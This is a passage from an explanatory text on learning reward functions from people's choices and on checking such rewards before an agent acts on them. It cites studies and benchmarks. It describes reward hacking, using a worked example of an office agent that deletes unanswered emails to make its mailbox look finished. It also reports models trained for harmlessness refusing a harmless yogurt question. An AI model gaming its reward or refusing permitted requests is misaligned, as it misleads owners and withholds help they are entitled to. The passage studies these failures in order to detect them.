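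The content of a constitution also depends on what people were choosing between. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares a constitution from the inverse method with one grounded in people's reasons and values. All 70 participant responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the second, and one participant described the first as "more focused on style". That focus could accurately reflect the data if most of the pairs differed mainly in style.

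### Whether a principle caused the choices

Matching a person's choices is weak evidence that a principle explains them, because the principle may only be correlated with the real cause. Suppose an agent's summary describes every approval it obtained, so mornings with more approvals tend to have longer summaries. "Prefer the morning with more approvals" and "prefer the longer summary" might then each match 80 per cent of the owner's choices. To tell their effects apart, the developer could write a short and a long version of each summary, containing the same facts, and choose at random which version the owner sees.

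The informative pairs are those in which the morning with more approvals has the shorter summary. If approvals alone caused the choices, the owner will pick that morning about 80 per cent of the time. If length alone did, the figure will fall to about 20 per cent, and anything in between suggests that both matter. The owner has to judge these new pairs personally, because a language model applying the principle would only show what the principle implies. The rewriting may change the tone as well as the length, so the developer should try several versions.

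If length does influence the owner's choices, the developer still has to ask, as with the confident summaries, whether the owner wants the agent to act on that influence.

### Reasoning that simple weights miss

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the US public to choose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney and to explain their choices aloud. Each participant discussed which facts about patients should count and then worked through three pairs. Two of the pairs came from the earlier study of repeated kidney choices and again divided people, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

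Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. Some, for instance, cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not whether the patient had one or two. Suppose having any dependants is worth two points to such a person, and a developer fits a single weight per dependant to equal numbers of the three possible pairings of patients with none, one or two dependants.

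| Dependants | How often the person picks the patient with more | What the fitted weight predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 88% | 71% |
| 2 against 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 against 0 | 88% | 86% |

The fitted weight is about 0.9 points per dependant, which matches nobody's view. If nearly all the pairs had compared one dependant with two, the weight would have been close to zero, and dependants would have seemed irrelevant. Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that this kind of mismatch, combined with unbalanced data, can even reverse which of two criteria looks more important.

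For other participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two thought child dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. One participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependants only if the two patients were close on years. A rule like that can produce choices that no scoring system can reproduce. Suppose that "close" means less than five years apart, and that three patients would gain 10, 14 and 18 years and have two, one and no dependants. The first patient beats the second and the second beats the third on dependants, but the third beats the first on years.

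The interviews also revealed different values that would look like the same weight. Some participants counted past drinking or smoking against a patient because it suggested that they wouldn't look after the new kidney. Others held patients responsible for damaging their health. Both views give heavy drinking a negative weight, but the first gives much less reason to penalise someone who has since recovered.

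Four participants changed their opinions as they talked, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. One participant first said that working hours shouldn't matter but then began to use them as a sign of quality of life, and a survey would have recorded the choice but not this change of mind.

The study doesn't rule out using weights. Many participants said weighing up features was closest to their own strategy, although they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Three pairs per person are also too few to test whether a more complicated model would predict choices better. People's explanations in interviews may leave out considerations that influenced their choices, so these explanations need the same experimental check as principles written by a language model.

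Developers can fix some of these problems by adding features that interviews suggest, such as whether a patient has any dependants. Kitch and Shah offer a more general method, which assumes only that doing better on a criterion never lowers the overall evaluation, and departs from a weighted sum only as far as the data support. On hotel ratings, it reduced the avoidable part of the prediction error by up to 69 per cent compared with linear regression, though the benefit was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. Their data were ratings of each criterion and an overall score, not pairwise choices. No method that gives each patient a single score, including this one, can fit the cycle of three patients.

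### Whether preferences can represent values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better formulas for preferences would not be enough. A preference only ranks two options. The values behind it are concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which both describe and judge an action, and people construct their preferences by applying these concepts to the case at hand. Someone who knows only the ranking is unlikely to extend it to new cases in a way that the person who holds the preference would endorse.

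They also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy and facing a severe risk of poverty, or moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and still not think them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

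Slightly improving one of two options can show whether someone sees them as equal or has no way to compare them. Suppose the office agent's owner can't choose between a morning on which the agent missed a deadline and one on which it slightly misled a client. If the two were equal, saving five more minutes on the first morning should make it better. If the owner still can't choose, no pair of scores describes their view. In practice the test would need many answers and an option to decline, because under the Bradley–Terry model the extra five minutes only raises the probability of choosing the first morning from 50 to 62 per cent.

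Someone who infers values from preferences can accept much of this and reply that choices only have to be evidence of values. The model behind the choices can be as rich as necessary, with separate rewards for honesty and helpfulness, and a neural network can learn what each involves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to implement their alternative, in which a person evaluates the options by each value, combines the evaluations where possible, and then decides. The agent also has to act when a deadline conflicts with honesty, and whatever it does will favour one of them. A developer who doesn't estimate that trade-off leaves it to chance.

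Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in treating values as inputs to a utility function but consider it insufficient. A weighted sum still assumes that conflicting values can always be traded off at some rate. They also doubt that a concept like helpfulness reduces to observable features, because judging whether an action helped someone requires working out what that person was trying to do. An agent does have to act, but if its model can represent a gap in the owner's preferences, it could leave that decision to the owner.

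The disagreement is partly about whether people have exchange rates before anyone asks for them. The kidney interviews support both sides, since many participants identified with a weighing strategy, while some worked out their views as they spoke.

It also depends on whether choices alone can teach a system what a value means. On this point the two-step method supports the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because it relies on people to apply the concept of control rather than extracting its meaning from their preferences. An owner can judge that one morning left them more in control and still prefer the other.

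None of this may affect an agent that faces the same few trade-offs every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. They object to relying on it for assistants with open-ended jobs, which will face conflicts between values that nobody has compared.

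## Checking the inferred reward before an agent acts on it

The developer of the office agent can test a fitted reward on choices left out of the fit, then on whole runs, then by training an agent on it, and finally under conditions that the data did not cover. Each check takes more effort than the one before and can catch errors that the earlier ones miss.

### Choices left out of the fit

The simplest check is to count how many held-back choices the reward predicts correctly. Even a perfect reward would get some wrong, because people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons.

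This does not make 68 per cent the ceiling. Someone who makes their usual choice 80 per cent of the time will agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a reward that always predicts the usual choice will be right 80 per cent of the time. If two independent answers to the same question agree with frequency a, the highest possible accuracy is between a and

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

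It is at the top of this range if all pairs are equally hard, and at the bottom if the choice is certain for some pairs and 50/50 for the rest.

*ReFigBench* (2026) reports an automated judge that matched people's choices 72.4 per cent of the time, although two people matched each other only 59.1 per cent of the time. With that much disagreement, the maximum accuracy under the formula is 71 per cent. The judge's score is slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance, since only 154 pairs had more than one annotator.

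Accuracy also depends on which pairs the developer tests. The same judge matched people 47 per cent of the time when its two scores were almost tied and 87 per cent when they were far apart. A robot reward in *Event2Reward* (2026) reached 95 per cent, but every test pair compared a successful run with a failed run of the same task. People also usually agree on whether a task was completed, which is easier to judge than whether the owner would have wanted it done that way. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on whether an agent had fully completed its task for 89 to 99 per cent of runs, depending on the agent.

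Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly the reward favours one option. The true reward, with the earlier weights of 0.1 and −2, implies an even split between A and B and 73 per cent for C over either. If the three pairs are equally common, it predicts 65 per cent of choices correctly. Changing the penalty to any other value below three points gives the same accuracy, even a penalty of zero, which treats unapproved actions as harmless. The developer should therefore also compare the predicted percentages with the actual ones. A penalty of zero predicts that the owner picks A over B 88 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 50 per cent.

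### Agreement over whole trajectories

A reward can predict choices between short segments and still rank whole runs wrongly, as in the earlier example of a constant added to every step.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well a reward's ordering of whole trajectories matches a person's. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the formula

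TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's judgement. TAC is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If the reward agrees with the owner on seven pairs of mornings, disagrees on two and ties one that the owner does not, TAC is 5 / √(10 × 9), or 0.53. Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus one, so it also ignores how much better one run is than another.

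Muslimani and colleagues first used TAC to help people write rewards by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, trying to match the preferences of an expert, who was one of the researchers. All of them saw the return that their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on rewards from those six landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on rewards from the other five. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), and its size is very uncertain with so few people. The five who didn't see the TAC could have worked out the agreement from the returns, so the benefit probably came from having a single number to improve.

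The researchers then turned TAC into a training loss called Soft-TAC:

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α[return of first − return of second])

Here y is 1 if the person chose the first trajectory and −1 if they chose the second, and α controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in return. When the reward strongly favours the trajectory the person rejected, cross-entropy still produces a large correction, while Soft-TAC levels off and produces almost none.

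| Task and measure | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Reacher (robot arm), true return | −30.6 | −23.3 | 0.055 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), true return | 991 | 1,011 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo 7 (racing game), lap time | 277.7 s | 270.7 s | 0.003 |

The only clear gain in the table is in the racing game, where the labels came from recorded lap times rather than people. Ignoring badly predicted choices can also mean ignoring a minority. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows, wrong labels stop affecting the best reward as long as most labels for each pair are right. In a divided team, though, the "wrong" labels may come from members with different values, and the three cautious members of the team of ten would then have no more influence than accidental clicks.

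*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues for TAC over testing trained agents, because training takes a lot of resources and TAC checks how the reward ranks all trajectories, not just the highest-ranked ones. But an agent trained on the reward seeks out the highest-ranked behaviour, so errors at the top of the ranking do the most damage.

### Training an agent on the reward

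Suppose the test data contain mornings A, B and C in equal numbers, plus one further morning in every hundred on which the agent deletes unanswered emails to make the mailbox look finished.

| Morning | Share of the data | True score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 33% | 2 | 2 |
| Deletes unanswered emails | 1% | −10 | 3 |

The inferred reward is off by only 0.13 points on average and puts fewer than 2 per cent of randomly drawn pairs in the wrong order. Yet an agent that maximises it deletes emails every morning and scores 12 points less than it could. A penalty for drifting from the reference model reduces this harm but doesn't prevent it. When the data show how the reference model behaves and τ is 0.5, the trained agent deletes emails on 15 per cent of mornings. Its average fitted score rises from 1.35 to 1.97, while its average true score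 falls from 1.22 to 0.02.

A simple bound shows when this can happen. Let E be the average error and d the share of the data that the rarest behaviour makes up. Then

regret of the optimised agent ≤ E / d

The agent picks the wrong behaviour only if the reward overrates that behaviour, underrates the best one, or both, and those errors must add up to at least the regret. Each error has a weight of at least d in the average, so the regret is at most E/d. In the example, this bound is 13 points and the regret is 12. A small enough average error therefore guarantees low regret when the data cover every behaviour. But for any fixed average error above zero, the reward can misjudge a sufficiently rare behaviour badly enough to make the regret large. An office agent can do so many things that most of them will never appear in the data.

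Developers call it reward hacking when a change of policy raises the fitted reward but lowers the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues which implies that, when an agent can vary its policy continuously, almost any imperfect reward can be hacked. The exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this result does not show how bad the resulting agent will be.

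In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret, a measure they adapted from formal work by Karwowski, Fluri and others. They trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of several responses, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore useful for comparing rewards, but rewards with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different models.

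An agent can also turn out badly when the reward ranks everything correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training can be arbitrarily slow if the reward gives nearly the same score to all the responses a model is likely to produce. The developer can distinguish this from reward hacking by watching the fitted score, which rises during hacking while people's opinion of the agent falls. When training is slow for this reason, neither changes much.

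A second reward model can catch some reward hacking before people look at the agent. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), language models trained mainly for harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward favoured the refusal, but a reward model not used in training penalised it. But two reward models fitted to the same misleading choices would probably give similar scores, so people still have to judge what the agent does.

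People who supervise an agent also miss errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology firm supervise an agent that operates a computer. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In a later study, a new interface helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and when they missed an error while using it, they were more confident that the agent was right.

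### Changed environments and purpose-built pairs

An agent may behave well under the conditions in which the owner made the choices and badly under others, as the transfer theorem showed. To test the office agent for this, the developer could copy the mailbox, change one condition (such as how quickly approvals arrive), and ask the owner to compare new runs.

Pairs that differ in one respect can distinguish between explanations that fit the original choices equally well. Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes such pairs. To make them, a language model edited the agent's text in a highly rated run to introduce a single fault, such as following a constraint that the user had since changed, and left the recorded tool calls and results unchanged.

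The benchmark has 1,171 pairs. The table gives the best results among six reward models that score each run separately and 12 general language models that read both runs and choose one. Newer models have replaced many of these.

| Type of task | Pairs | Best reward model | Best language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one request, easy | 144 | 79.9% | 84.6% |
| Planning, one request, hard | 158 | 74.1% | 74.8% |
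| Planning, several requests, easy | 109 | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Planning, several requests, hard | 73 | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 58.5% | 84.8% |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 275 | 66.9% | 75.6% |

No model did best on every task. GPT-5 judged refusals best but scored 46 per cent on the hardest planning tasks, slightly worse than guessing. A developer whose agent handles both kinds of task would learn little from GPT-5's average of 69 per cent.

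Longer runs were harder to judge, though accuracy did not fall steadily. It averaged 59 per cent for runs of up to five turns, 68 per cent for 16 to 20 turns and 58 per cent for more than 30. On those longest runs, the judges that compared two runs scored 66 per cent and the separate reward models 52 per cent. When length was measured instead in tokens, the units of text that a model reads, several evaluators fell below chance on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, and accuracy declined most sharply for the judges that had to read both runs at once.

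The judges tended to favour runs with unnecessary tool calls over efficient direct answers, and they often failed to penalise a safety violation that followed a long stretch of good work. These mistakes would matter for an office agent, because one trained on such judgements could score well by making tool calls it didn't need.

Wang and colleagues also used the evaluators to pick the best of four runs by another agent. Picking the first run gave a score of 48.7 on a separate tool-use benchmark. An evaluator with 70 per cent accuracy on Plan-RewardBench raised this to 55.1, while one with 51 per cent raised it to only 49.4. Perfect selection would have given 61.5. Higher accuracy helped here, but training optimises against a reward much more strongly than choosing among four runs does.

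### What users value and what they miss

Plan-RewardBench tests judgements against written criteria, whereas *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects users' own preferences. A user sets a task, and two unnamed agents attempt it on identical virtual computers. The user then watches recordings of both, picks a winner and marks whether each run was correct. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

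Users ranked the agents differently than fixed benchmarks did. On two web benchmarks, Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 took the top two places among the agents compared and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came third, but users ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet above both. CoAct-1, which can write code and call tools directly, had a reported record score of 60.1 per cent on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. Users ranked it fifth and marked 42 per cent of its runs as correct, although only 110 votes involved it.

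Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Of 1,000 tasks that users submitted, only 207 resembled those in the OSWorld benchmark. The ranking changed when the researchers calculated it separately for the similar and dissimilar tasks, with UI-TARS-1.5 doing better on the similar ones. Users and a benchmark can therefore rank two agents in opposite orders even if both apply the same standards.

Users seemed to care about how the agents worked. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many, and users sometimes preferred a failed run in which the agent had understood the request or tried to correct itself. People may like being consulted, which would matter for an office agent, but better agents may also be better at knowing when to ask. To separate these explanations, the developer could show people the same run with and without the question.

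Other preferences may reflect what users could not see. CoAct-1's tool calls sometimes failed in ways that did not appear in the recording. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. A user who prefers careful-looking work may value care itself, or may take it as a sign that the answer is right. Users' correctness marks cannot show which, because someone who misses an error will mark the run as correct.

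A developer could test the inferred reward by first checking independently whether each run succeeded. The developer could then find the pairs in which a user preferred the run that failed, show the user the failure and ask again. If the user switches, they probably missed the error the first time. If not, they may value something else about the run, and the developer can ask what it is.

### Finding the cause of a failed check

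Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the table gives the likeliest cause and the data that would test it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next data to collect |
|---|---|---|
| The reward predicts choices poorly, and people often reverse their own answers | Close calls or inattention | Repeats of the same pairs, with "same" and "can't tell" as options |
| The reward predicts choices poorly, but people's answers are stable | A missing feature or the wrong preference model | Reasons for choices, and pairs that start from the same state |
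| Predictions are good for some evaluators and poor for others | Different values | Many answers from each person, with a record of who gave them |
| Predictions are good for segments and poor for whole runs | A constant added to every step | Comparisons of complete runs of different lengths |
| The fitted score rises during training while people's opinion of the agent falls | Reward hacking | Comparisons of the trained agent's own runs, including rare ones |
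| Neither the fitted score nor people's opinion changes much during training | Scores too close together for this agent | Comparisons of runs that the agent already produces often |
| The agent does well until conditions change | A reward that fits only the old conditions | Choices between runs under the new conditions |
| Two sets of values predict the choices equally well | Features that always occurred together | Pairs in which only one of the features differs |
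| People change their choice after seeing the full record | Something they had missed | New choices based on full logs and independently checked results |
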